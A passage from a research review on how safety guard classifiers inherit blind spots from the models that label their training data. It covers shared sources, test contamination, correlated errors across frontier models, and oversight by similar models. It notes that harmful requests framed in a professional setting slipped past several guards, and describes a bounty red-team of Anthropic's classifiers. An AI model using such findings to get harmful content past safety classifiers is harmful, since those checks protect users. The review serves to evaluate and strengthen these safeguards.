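They also trained one small student without the corrections, and its overall scores changed by no more than chance could explain. The corrections affected only about 2% of the training data, and an average over thousands of test items is a poor way to detect a narrow blind spot.

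### Sources that recur under different names

Some shared sources are hard to spot because developers give them different names. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, presents a guard with a built-in "safety taxonomy". *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that follows a "safety constitution". The taxonomy and the constitution both take their lists of harms from S-Eval, a safety benchmark with nine broad areas of risk. The ConsisGuard team, which includes other Alibaba researchers, mentions this in an appendix.

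The YuFeng-XGuard team chose S-Eval, arguing that a new private standard could bring its own biases and inconsistencies. An established taxonomy makes guards easier to compare, but anything S-Eval leaves out is missing from the default policy of both guards.

The two guards differ more in their labels. For YuFeng-XGuard, large models such as Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 labelled the data according to S-Eval, and a stronger model checked the results. Some of the new labels reversed the original ones, and the team filtered out a portion of these conflicting examples. This step affected about 10% of the data. It keeps some wrong labels out, but it also leaves the guard with fewer training examples of the kinds of input that labellers dispute. ConsisGuard's teacher only wrote an explanation for the existing label it received with each example, so it could give a bad reason for a verdict but could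 not change it.

The table below sets out the sources for each guard.

| Guard | Who wrote the examples | Who labelled them | Content policy | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (2024) | Mostly GPT-4 and smaller models | Mostly GPT-4; some earlier human labels and OpenAI's moderation service | The developers' 13 harm categories | A 7-billion-parameter language model |
| Constitutional Classifiers (2025) | A helpful-only model; contractors for some harmless queries | Labels appear to follow from the instructions to the writing model | Anthropic's constitution | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, later Claude 3.5 Haiku |
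| Aegis 2.0 guard (2025) | Earlier prompt collections; Mistral and Gemma models for responses | Twelve people; three models for some responses | NVIDIA's, drawing on OpenAI, Google, Meta and MLCommons | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Qwen3Guard (2025) | Qwen and DeepSeek models; some people | Qwen models; some people | The Qwen team's own | Qwen3 |
| Protect (2025) | Public datasets and private company data | Original labellers, with changes by Gemini 2.5 Pro | FutureAGI's four categories | Gemma 3n |
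| Students of Llama Guard 3 (2026) | 19 public datasets | Llama Guard 3 8B, with some corrections | Seven categories based on MLCommons | Various, including Qwen2.5 0.5B |
| YuFeng-XGuard (2026) | Public datasets, including S-Eval; Qwen, DeepSeek and OpenAI models for missing responses | Large models such as Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 | S-Eval | Qwen3 |
| ConsisGuard (2026) | Existing datasets; a teacher for the explanations | The datasets' original labellers | S-Eval | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models |

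Guards with different policies can share a labeller. Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard follow separate lists of harms, but both are built on Qwen3, and both teams name Qwen3-235B among their labelling models. A company that used the two guards together would get less variety than it might expect from their names.

Developers also trained WildGuard, Aegis 2.0 and the student models of Llama Guard 3 on prompts from conversations that Anthropic published. In these conversations, people tried to provoke harmful answers or chose the less harmful of two answers. MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, influenced the content policies of both Aegis 2.0 and the student models of Llama Guard 3.

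Combining many datasets adds less variety than their number implies. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues merged 19 datasets, including both WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, which overlapping teams built with the same WildTeaming method. Merging datasets also doesn't necessarily fill gaps in their coverage. Ghosh and colleagues found little about suicide, self-harm or the sexual abuse of children in WildGuardMix, and self-harm was still the rarest harm in the merged set, with roughly 1,300 of 97,000 prompts.

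### When the teacher also labels the test

A shared source causes a further problem when it also supplies the test. Suppose seven of a test's ten harmful answers are obvious, such as instructions for a weapon, and the other three are friendly cleaning tips that would fill a bathroom with toxic gas. The teacher labels the seven obvious answers harmful and the three tips safe.

A student model that has learned this perfectly flags the seven obvious answers and passes the three tips. A guard from an unrelated source flags all three tips but misses one of the obvious answers.

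| Guard | Score with the teacher's labels | Score with correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's student | 10 out of 10 | 7 out of 10 |
| The unrelated guard | 6 out of 10 | 9 out of 10 |

When the test uses the teacher's labels, the worse guard gets a perfect score. The better guard loses a point for each dangerous tip it catches, because those catches count as false alarms. A developer who chose by this test would pick the guard with the blind spot.

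The test would also hide misses that two guards share. Another student of the same teacher could pass the same three tips and also score ten out of ten. The developer would then record no misses for either guard and conclude that the pair was safe, although both pass 30% of the harmful answers.

Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, connects the testing of guards with incorporation bias, a problem in medical research that occurs when a diagnostic test contributes to the verdict later used to judge it. If doctors use a blood test to help decide who counts as ill, the test will seem good at finding illness. The match with guards is not exact, because a student guard's teacher labels the test rather than the student itself, but the student has learned to match its teacher's labels. A similar worry, called preference leakage, arises when a language model judges the answers of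 models that learned from it.

Xiao also gives an example from computer security. AVClass, a tool that sorts malicious software into families, relies on labels from antivirus programs, and so did some of its tests. Its accuracy was substantially lower on a later dataset with labels from experts' reports. The datasets also differed in other ways, so Xiao does not attribute the whole drop to the labels.

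Protect comes close to the ten-item example. Gemini reviewed 48,218 text items, exactly the number in the training and test sets combined, and the image counts also match. Gemini therefore seems to have revised the test labels too. Avinash and colleagues report that Protect outperformed WildGuard, Llama Guard 4 and GPT-4.1, but that comparison partly measures how closely each guard's output matches Gemini's labels, and only Protect was trained on those labels. Protect may still be the better guard if Gemini's corrections were right.

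Da Cruz Filho and colleagues took care to avoid this. They tested their students on a "gold" set of 6,361 prompts, meaning a set whose labels they trust. The labels came from the benchmarks that supplied the prompts, not from Llama Guard 3. They point out that if the teacher had labelled the gold set, every score would have measured agreement with the teacher. They also removed from the training data any prompt identical to one in the gold set.

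The team used the gold set to choose Llama Guard 3 from several candidate teachers, which may slightly inflate that teacher's scores. The team also had to map each benchmark's categories to its own seven, and nobody compared the result with human judgment. An error in that mapping would affect the scores of the teacher and all the students.

Human labels are a better safeguard, but the training and test sets can still share a source of inputs. Three people labelled each item in WildGuard's test set, and the majority label was used. But the prompts and responses came from the same mostly synthetic process as the training data. If GPT-4 and the smaller models never wrote a certain kind of harmful message, it would be missing from both sets, and even perfect human labels could not reveal the gap.

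The last check on that test set also slightly favoured GPT-4's judgments. The team ran GPT-4 over the finished labels and rechecked the items where it disagreed with the annotators. This could not catch mistakes that GPT-4 and the annotators shared. Each label has only two possible values, so any correction made the label match GPT-4's. Rao and colleagues do not say how many labels changed, so the effect may be tiny.

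Guards seem to perform better on their own developers' tests. In the Qwen team's comparison, Llama Guard 3 scored 76.4 on the prompts in both WildGuard's test set and NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 test set, which suggests the two sets are about equally hard for a guard from another developer. WildGuard scored 88.9 on its own test and 80.7 on NVIDIA's, while NVIDIA's NemoGuard scored 86.8 on NVIDIA's test and 81.6 on WildGuard's. This advantage could come from similar prompts in a guard's training data and its developer's test, or from a similar definition of harmful content, which is legitimate for a guard to learn.

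Test sets differ in how they label borderline cases. Qwen3Guard can label content "controversial", and the user decides whether to treat that as unsafe. On the original Aegis test, the largest version scored 91.4 when controversial prompts counted as unsafe and 76.0 when they counted as safe. On ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, it scored 68.9 when they counted as unsafe and 82.8 when they counted as safe. The guard's judgments were the same under both settings. The Qwen team's headline average uses whichever setting scored higher on each test, an advantage the other guards in the comparison did not have.

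### Scores on newly written prompts

Writing new test prompts is one way to avoid a shared source. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten public guards on 1,300 prompts from published datasets and 145 new ones. It reports separate results on the two sets for nine of the guards, and all nine did worse on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard was the most accurate on the published prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones.

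Young suggests that some guards may have been trained on the published prompts, a problem called contamination. This is plausible, because developers often reuse benchmarks as training data. For example, Da Cruz Filho and colleagues trained their student models on HarmBench, which the Qwen team used as a test. But Young says the results cannot prove contamination, and there are at least three other plausible explanations.

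First, the mix of prompts changed. About 38% of the published prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A guard that passes almost everything gets the harmless prompts right, so its accuracy will fall on a test with few of them, even if it recognises harm as well as before. The last column below shows the score each guard would get on the new prompts if only the mix had changed, estimated from its accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts across the whole test. The estimates are rough, partly because Young's counts by source add up to 100 more prompts than the stated total.

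| Guard | Published prompts | New prompts | Expected from the new mix alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 83% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 79% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 78% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 51% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 27% |

The new mix explains nearly all of the fall for Llama Guard 3 8B and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2, but only a small part of it for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard. Those two missed far more of the harmful requests that Young wrote.

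The new requests were also harder because Young often placed them in a professional setting, such as business or research, while many published prompts ask openly for something harmful. Young acknowledges a possible bias towards attack styles that seemed likely to succeed. A guard could therefore do better on the open requests even if it had never seen any of the published prompts.

Finally, Young and the guards' developers may disagree about what is harmful. One of the new prompts Young uses to illustrate the guards' failures is "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?" (Social engineering means tricking people into giving up information or access.) Many content policies would allow that question, and a guard that follows such a policy is right to let it through.

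WildGuard's developers list their data, and the list includes none of the three collections from which Young took the published attacks. Some well-known attacks may have reached WildGuard through the messages from real users, but large-scale copying seems unlikely. WildGuard still fell by 46 points, which suggests that a guard can do much worse on new prompts without having memorised the old ones.

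The falls are also weak evidence of inherited blind spots. Guards trained on similar collections of openly harmful prompts could all have trouble with harm in a professional setting, but such requests could also be hard for any guard. Young did not compare guards that share sources with guards that do not.

A better test would combine new prompts with labels from people who had no connection to the training data. Anthropic did something similar for its prototype, inviting 405 outsiders to attack the system for rewards of up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours, nobody found a method that worked on all ten forbidden questions, although some people extracted some harmful information. The attackers' inputs did not come from the model that generated the training data, so they could expose gaps that a synthetic test would miss. The forbidden questions covered only chemical, biological,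 radiological and nuclear dangers.

### From a shared source to shared mistakes

Developers' papers show that common sources exist, and sometimes that the connection is close, but they cannot show that two guards are unrelated. Meta and Google, as Ghosh and colleagues point out, have not released the data they used to train Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, so an outsider cannot know what either guard has in common with any other.

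A common source also does not prove that guards make the same mistakes. Llama Guard 3 and its students all did badly on harmful advice, catching only about 14% of it on the full gold set. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues blame the category, because models of very different sizes and designs all failed, and they argue that advice often does not look harmful by itself. They may be right, but Llama Guard 3 labelled the students' training data, so students that had copied its errors would also fail regardless of their size or design. An error in translating the benchmark's categories would produce the same pattern.

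Across all kinds of harm, Llama Guard 3 missed 1,520 of the 5,761 harmful prompts in the gold set, and its largest student missed 1,683. If the misses were independent, the two guards would share about 444 of them. If the student had inherited all of the teacher's misses, they would share 1,520. Here too, the published totals are consistent with either number, and only a prompt-by-prompt comparison could show which is closer to the actual overlap.

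## Audits of the mistakes frontier models make as labellers, and whether different models share them

A guard can inherit only the mistakes its teacher makes, and a second teacher helps only if it makes different ones. Audits that compare model labels with human labels show what kinds of mistakes to expect. There is more evidence on whether different models share their mistakes, but most of it comes from quizzes and forecasts rather than safety labels.

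### Hateful and sarcastic comments in Bengali

*MultiSoc-4D* (Pramanik, Antu and colleagues, 2026) used ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok to label more than 58,000 Bengali comments from six social media platforms. Each model labelled a different quarter of the comments, and all four labelled the same fifth. The models recorded each comment's topic and sentiment, and whether it was hateful or sarcastic. People then labelled a sample of 500 comments under the same guidelines.

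| Labeller | Comments called hateful | Comments called sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| People | 46 | 35 |
| Claude | 26 | 33 |
| ChatGPT | 9 | 12 |
| Gemini | 11 | 2 |
| Grok | 10 | 7 |

Pramanik and colleagues calculate that the models missed an average of 79.9% of the hateful comments and 75% of the sarcastic ones. Some ratios in their text disagree with their tables, but the counts show that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok each missed at least 35 of the 46 hateful comments, and Claude missed at least 20, even if every comment they flagged was hateful. With so few hateful comments in the sample, the true miss rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

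The instructions probably explain some of the leniency. Every labeller had to answer "No" when a comment was unclear, and the models' prompt also included an instruction to prioritise neutral labels where appropriate. Pramanik and colleagues conclude that the instructions caused the leniency, because models from four companies all showed it. But the human labellers had the same default and still found far more hate, and the researchers leave a test of other labelling schemes to future work. The models' own caution or their weaker grasp of Bengali could therefore also be responsible.

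The guidelines also define hate broadly, as any attack on someone's identity or personhood. One of their examples of a hateful comment only calls a person useless. A model that applies a narrower definition of hate speech might label that comment as not hateful, even when given this one.

For a guard's developer, the default label for doubtful cases matters most. If the content policy sets that default to "safe", the teacher model will consistently make errors on the inputs where harm is hardest to see.

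### Labellers that flag too much

*A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) reports the opposite mistake in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters called 96.9% of the test items abusive when given no examples. GPT-4o did much better, with an F1 score of 71, but a small model trained for the task still beat it by 15 points. Missing context was part of the difficulty, since Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored almost 13 points higher when the prompt included the title and description of the related video.

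A model's training may influence which way it errs. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) reviews several audits, including one by Zhang, Hangya and Fraser (2025). It reports that models trained to follow instructions, such as Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, flagged too little content as abusive, while models tuned on human feedback, such as Llama 2 Chat and GPT-3.5, flagged too much. These tendencies held across several datasets and prompts. Zhang and colleagues attribute the under-flagging to training data made up mostly of harmless examples, and the over-flagging to safety tuning that rewards caution.

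Llama 2 Chat and GPT-3.5 share this bias even though they come from different companies, so a developer who replaced one with the other would have kept it. However, ChatGPT, which OpenAI also tuned on human feedback, flagged far too few of the Bengali comments, when the pattern would predict too many. The language and the instructions can apparently outweigh the effect of training.

Models have particular trouble with implicit abuse, which avoids slurs and open threats. Kath and colleagues report that Jaremko, Gromann and Wiegand (2025) found the same model could call a sentence harmful under one prompt template and neutral under another. Models often relied on surface cues, so they missed euphemisms and flagged harmless sentences that mentioned sensitive groups. If a developer labels a whole dataset with one template, the errors that template causes become consistent across the dataset,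 and a guard can learn them.

Some teacher models also write explanations for the guard to learn from, as ConsisGuard's teacher did. The review describes work by Meguellati and colleagues (2025) in which language models often cleaned up toxic wording when explaining it, which left out the cues a classifier needs. Such explanations can therefore make training less effective even when the teacher's labels are correct.

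### How far to trust the human labels

People disagree most about the subtle content that models also miss. Hartvigsen and colleagues (2022) built a large set of mostly implicit toxic statements and found only moderate agreement among their annotators. Agreement was also moderate when people judged responses for WildGuard's test set. The review also cites Yao, Foo and Binnewies (2024), who found that annotators prone to putting themselves down labelled more messages harmful than other annotators.

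Pramanik and colleagues describe how people labelled their 500 comments but don't report how often those people agreed, and they caution that the human labels are "not a final correction". Disagreement about what counts as hate probably explains some of the 80% miss rate. It is unlikely to explain most of it, because people would have to be wrong about at least 37 of the 46 comments they called hateful for ChatGPT's total of 9 hateful comments to be correct.

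The four models agreed on almost every comment, which is weak evidence that they were right, or even that they judged comments in the same way. All four answered "No" to sarcasm on about 96% of the comments they all labelled, but four models that each flagged a random 1% of comments would do the same. Fleiss' kappa, a version of the kappa score for more than two labellers, corrects for such chance agreement. For sarcasm it was almost exactly 0, the level expected by chance, and no comment was called sarcastic by all four models. For hate it was just under 0.39, so the models' flags did overlap, perhaps because some comments were openly hateful.

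ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok together flagged at most 30 different comments as hateful, so all three missed at least 16 of the 46. Assuming every flag was correct, all three would have missed about 22 of the same comments if their misses were independent, and 35 if their misses overlapped as much as possible. Labellers that flag so few comments will share many misses even if their mistakes have no common cause.

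### The same wrong answer from different companies

Much larger studies have used tests with known answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would have matched a third of the time. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, 349 models answered 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options. When two of those models were both wrong, their answers matched 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random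 choices.

Kim and colleagues then estimated how much each shared feature added to the match rate, holding the other measured features constant. The last row below gives the sum of their coefficients for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

| Feature of the pair | Added on HELM | Added on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | 2.2 points | 6.6 points |
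| Same base architecture | No consistent data | 7.6 points |
| Both more accurate than average | 13.5 points | 5.0 points |

On HELM, choosing two highly accurate models raised the match rate about six times as much as choosing two from the same company. This is awkward for guard developers, who want accurate teachers and may hope that a model from a second company will make different mistakes.

Models from different companies can also be closely related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two. A developer who used one model to label training data for one guard and the other model for a second guard would appear to have two independent teachers, but might get little more variety than from one.

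The same study had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared their ratings with human ratings for 450 of the résumé-job pairings. This task is closer to safety labelling because it calls for judgment. For two models from different companies, the differences from the human ratings typically had a correlation of about 0.65, and coming from the same company made no clear difference.

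Kim and colleagues' leaderboard match rate does not transfer directly to guards, because a safety label usually has only two values. If two labellers both get a harmful message wrong, both have called it safe, so their wrong answers always match. The relevant measure for guards is how often both labellers are wrong on the same message, which the match rate leaves out.

### CAPA and the trend with capability

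Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that does apply to two-valued labels. It builds on an older one called error consistency, which starts with the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong. Accurate models score highly on that share even if they are unrelated, so error consistency subtracts what chance would produce:

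error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the earlier example, each guard misses 10% of harmful inputs, and both miss 4.6% of them. Their expected agreement is 82% (both right on 81%, both wrong on 1%) and their observed agreement is 89.2%, so the error consistency is 0.072 / 0.18, or 0.4. This equals phi, as it always does when two guards have the same miss rate.

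Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), changes the two agreement terms. Two different wrong answers no longer count as agreement, and the measure uses the probability that each model gives to each option, not just its top choice. The observed term is

Σ p1(option) · p2(option), averaged over all questions

which is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities. The expected term imagines two unrelated models that are as accurate as the real ones and spread the rest of their probability evenly over the wrong options. With only two options and no probabilities, CAPA reduces to error consistency.

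Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after CAPA's correction for accuracy. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and using a different architecture, Mamba, did not seem to prevent it.

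Goel and colleagues found that all nine models they tested as judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate (51% against 41%) on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. A guard's test set labelled by another company's model may therefore still be biased if that model makes the same kinds of mistakes as the guard's teacher.

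Goel and colleagues trained larger "student" models on labels from smaller "teacher" models, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. Students improved more when their mistakes had differed more from the teacher's before training. Differences in accuracy explained some of this, but a weaker correlation between similarity of mistakes and improvement (−0.35) remained after controlling for them. A guard such as YuFeng-XGuard, which used Qwen models both as a labeller and as its base, may therefore have had less to gain from its labels than one built on an unrelated model.

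### Forecasts that are wrong together

Spiro (2026) reports even higher correlations in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome (1 if the answer was yes, 0 if it was no). The models' errors had a correlation of 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini.

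The events had already happened, so the models' training data might have covered some of them. When Spiro removed 154 questions on which all three models were extremely confident and right, the average correlation rose only from 0.77 to 0.78.

But subtracting the same outcome from both forecasts is enough to produce a high correlation. Suppose two models know nothing about the future, and each forecasts 40% or 60% at random, independently of the other. If half the events happen, the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.96, because the outcome shifts both errors by 100 percentage points, while the random choice shifts each by only 20. So 0.77 should not be compared with zero. Spiro compares it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from earlier research on different questions. The résumé study has a milder form of the same problem, because any mistake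 in a human rating counts against every model.

Spiro also compared the models' average errors by topic with those of the site's human forecasters. Before ChatGPT's release, people overestimated the probabilities on technology questions by an average of 25 percentage points, and the models overestimated them by almost exactly the same amount. Spiro suggests that the models learned human biases from human writing. The evidence is weak because the comparison covers only five topics, but if Spiro is right, people who label harmful content may also share some of the models' blind spots.

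### How much agreement is too much

All these studies compare observed agreement with a baseline, the agreement that unrelated models would show. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that the choice of baseline can determine the result. Nikhil Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues.

The baselines in the two leaderboard studies treat all questions as equally hard. Jo and colleagues replaced them with a model from educational testing, called item response theory, which gives each question its own difficulty:

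P(model j answers item i correctly) = Φ(aᵢ·θⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the ability of model j, dᵢ is how easy the item is, and aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Φ turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Jo and colleagues treated each answer option as a separate item, so the baseline can also account for a wrong option that almost all models tend to choose. They then measured how much correlation the baseline left unexplained.

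On HELM, most of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Using a baseline that ignores difficulty means treating the variance term in Eckhardt and Lee's theory as evidence of a link between models.

Goel and colleagues had checked whether difficulty explained why similarity increases with capability, and decided that it was not a serious problem because similarity rose only slightly on harder questions. Their check did not cover the overall level of similarity, much of which difficulty could still explain.

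Accounting for question difficulty creates a new problem, because researchers have to estimate difficulty from the models' own mistakes. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlations that remained after this adjustment fell to the level of noise, although those models probably have a lot in common. The analysis had treated the models' shared mistakes as evidence that the questions were hard. When they added models from other companies, which got some of those questions right, the correlations among OpenAI's models reappeared.

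An example with invented numbers shows both effects. Two companies' models label 1,000 harmful messages, of which 800 are blunt and 200 are phrased as friendly advice. Each model misses 5% of the blunt messages and 30% of the friendly ones, or 100 in total. The models' misses are independent within each kind of message, so on average they share 20 misses, of which 2 are blunt messages and 18 are friendly ones.

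| What the baseline allows for | Joint misses expected | Joint misses observed | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's overall accuracy | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Accuracy, plus difficulty estimated from the two models | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Accuracy, plus difficulty estimated from people who miss 5% of each kind | 10 | 20 | 10 |

The models make twice as many joint misses as the first baseline predicts. Under the second, the difficulty of friendly messages explains the joint misses, with no further link between the models. The third uses people as the reference, and since people find the friendly messages no harder than the blunt ones, the excess reappears. The same 20 messages get through under all three baselines, but the repair differs. If all available models do poorly on friendly advice, a teacher from a third company will not help much, but human labellers might.

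Jo and colleagues prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement, so they advise researchers to choose a baseline for theoretical reasons, include varied models and questions, and check whether the result holds under other reasonable choices. They find the HELM data inconclusive, because its models may be too similar to reveal what they share. The Hugging Face results were clearer. Those models formed two clusters that matched who had built them better than which subjects they were good at, and Jo and colleagues conclude that some of their agreement comes from common origins.

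### From quizzes to safety labels

Quiz results may exaggerate how similar good labellers are. If an answer key is wrong on 20 of 1,000 questions, two models that know the right answers will both be marked wrong on those 20 for giving the same answers. The more accurate the models, the larger the share of their recorded errors that comes from the key. Kim's and Goel's teams both found that similarity rises with capability, and mistakes in answer keys could cause some of that rise. Human safety labels are less certain than most quiz answers, so an audit that relied on them could exaggerate similarity even more.

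Labelling mistakes also have different causes from mistakes on quizzes and forecasts. A model usually fails a quiz question because it lacks a fact or reasons badly, and it fails a forecast because the future is uncertain. A labeller can understand what a message says and still mislabel it because it misreads the tone or applies a rule too narrowly. Two models with the same gaps in chemistry may draw the line between blunt and dangerous advice in different places.

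However, quizzes don't test the effect of shared instructions, which could make safety labellers more alike. A developer who uses two companies' models as teachers will normally give both the same content policy and much the same prompt. If the policy says to choose "safe" in unclear cases, both models may do so. The Bengali comments suggest that this can happen with models from four companies at once, regardless of how similar their quiz answers are.

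Even there, Claude flagged more than twice as many comments as hateful as any other model did. It also called 231 comments negative, while people called 90 negative and no other model called more than 29. A developer who added Claude as a second labeller would probably have caught hateful comments that the first labeller missed, but might have needed people to check for the extra false alarms.

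## Experiments on whether a classifier copies its teacher's mistakes

A student classifier can inherit its teacher's mistakes in three ways. It copies wrong labels if the teacher marks a dangerous cleaning tip "safe" and the student learns to do the same. It inherits gaps in coverage if the teacher uses the word "bleach" in every such tip it writes, so the student never trains on one that uses a brand name instead. In hidden transfer, the student picks up a trait of the teacher from data that seem unrelated to that trait. Researchers have tested all three, but mostly on tasks other than guard classification.

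### Border-control comments on TikTok

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, ran the experiment closest to how developers build guards. They trained small classifiers to spot hostility towards immigrants in German comments on political parties' TikTok accounts. Some classifiers learned from 3,800 labels by crowdworkers, and others from about 25,000 labels by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Each labeller judged whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. For the test set, the majority vote of at least three people counted as the correct label.

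Both models labeled too many comments about border control as hostile. Of 51 such comments, people labeled 17 hostile, GPT-5.2 labeled 42, and Qwen3.5 labeled 45. Most of the extra flagged comments that Hakimi and colleagues examined attacked politicians or policy decisions, such as the opening of Germany's border in 2015, rather than immigrants.

The students seem to have learned the same mistake. Border control was the topic of about 1% of the test comments, but its share of the false alarms was 5.1 times that for classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels and 4.1 times that for those trained on Qwen3.5's. For classifiers trained on human labels it was 2.4 times that, so the topic was also difficult without a model as the teacher.

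The problem barely showed in the overall scores, since leaving out border control changed the average F1 by at most 0.004. GPT-5.2's labels produced classifiers with a higher average F1 than human labels did for three of the four base models, and they cost $28 instead of $316, so a developer who looked only at overall scores would have chosen GPT-5.2's labels.

However, the test set contained only about 11 border-control comments. Judging by total false alarms, classifiers trained on human labels wrongly flagged three or four of these on average, and those trained on model labels wrongly flagged six to eight. Each average covers 40 training runs, but every run was tested on the same few comments. Border-control comments were also hard for people to judge, and any two annotators agreed on only about 61% of those that several people labelled. The classifiers trained on model labels also had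 more than six times as many training examples, which may explain some of the difference.

The overall balance of false alarms and misses is better evidence because it draws on about 1,000 test comments. Hakimi and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 label the same comments using a single question and a broader definition of hostility that included opposition to immigration policy. The ranges below cover the four base models.

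| Source of the training labels | Comments labelled hostile | Students' false alarms per miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, two questions | 21.8% | 1.9 to 2.4 |
| GPT-5.2, one question | 30.2% | 2.8 to 3.7 |
| Qwen3.5, two questions | 30.6% | 2.8 to 3.4 |

Stricter labels produced stricter students on all four base models. The first two rows use the same comments and teacher, so the prompt probably caused the difference between them. A guard can therefore inherit a tendency from its teacher's instructions as well as from the teacher itself.

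Switching teachers would have helped on some topics but not on others. Both models flagged far too many comments about border control. On welfare and economic competition, people flagged 33% of comments, GPT-5.2 flagged 34%, and Qwen3.5 flagged 49%.

The students of both models were also more confident in their mistakes. Their confidence was above 0.9 for 11% to 39% of their errors, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. Here too, the students' larger training sets may partly explain the difference. A company that sends only low-confidence cases to human reviewers would catch fewer of the students' errors.

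### Rare classes and unstable students

Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, compared human labels with labels from two small Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. They trained a RoBERTa classifier five times on each set of labels. The source of the labels made almost no difference on film reviews, but it made a large difference on tweets, where the classifier had to tell hate speech from merely offensive language.

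| Labels for the tweets | Accuracy | F1, averaged over classes | Same prediction in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 91.1% | 75.2 | 88.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.9% | 65.2 | 47.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.9% | 56.5 | 77.5% |

The F1 score fell much further than accuracy because it gives rare classes as much weight as common ones. Lu and Smith read through the errors and found that the teacher and its student both did badly on the rare classes. This is consistent with the student copying the teacher's labels, but rare classes are harder to learn from any labels. Even with human labels, F1 was 16 points below accuracy.

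The last column is evidence against simple copying. The classifiers trained on the 3B model's labels agreed across all five runs on fewer than half of the tweets, whereas students that reproduced their teacher's errors exactly would have made the same predictions in every run. Labels from a poor teacher can thus add many mistakes that vary from one student to the next, and a second guard has some chance of catching those.

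Students of the Qwen models also stopped improving sooner as Lu and Smith added more labels, as the theory of systematic label errors predicts.

Lu and Smith then tried to repair the 7B model's labels. They had it label each tweet several times, with different examples in the prompt, and used the human label wherever its answers conflicted. The F1 rose from 56.5 to 74.1, almost the score with human labels. Replacing the model's lowest-confidence labels instead raised it only to 61.4. Much of the damage therefore seems to have come from labels that depended on the examples in the prompt. This check would miss any error that the teacher repeats under every prompt.

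The sizes of these effects may not carry over to guards with stronger teachers.

### A blind spot that synthetic data did not reinforce

Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, found that synthetic data did not consistently worsen a known blind spot, though they had expected it to. Their task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Models often assume that the second sentence follows if all its words appear in the first. This shortcut fails on pairs such as "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog".

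Zhang and Pavlick trained one copy of Llama 2 to classify sentence pairs and another to write them. Both learned from MultiNLI, a large collection of labelled pairs. The writing model received a label, such as "follows", and had to write two sentences to fit it. Zhang and Pavlick then trained the classifier further on up to 73,080 of these synthetic pairs. They did this with six versions of the classifier, which had started with between 0 and about 392,000 MultiNLI examples.

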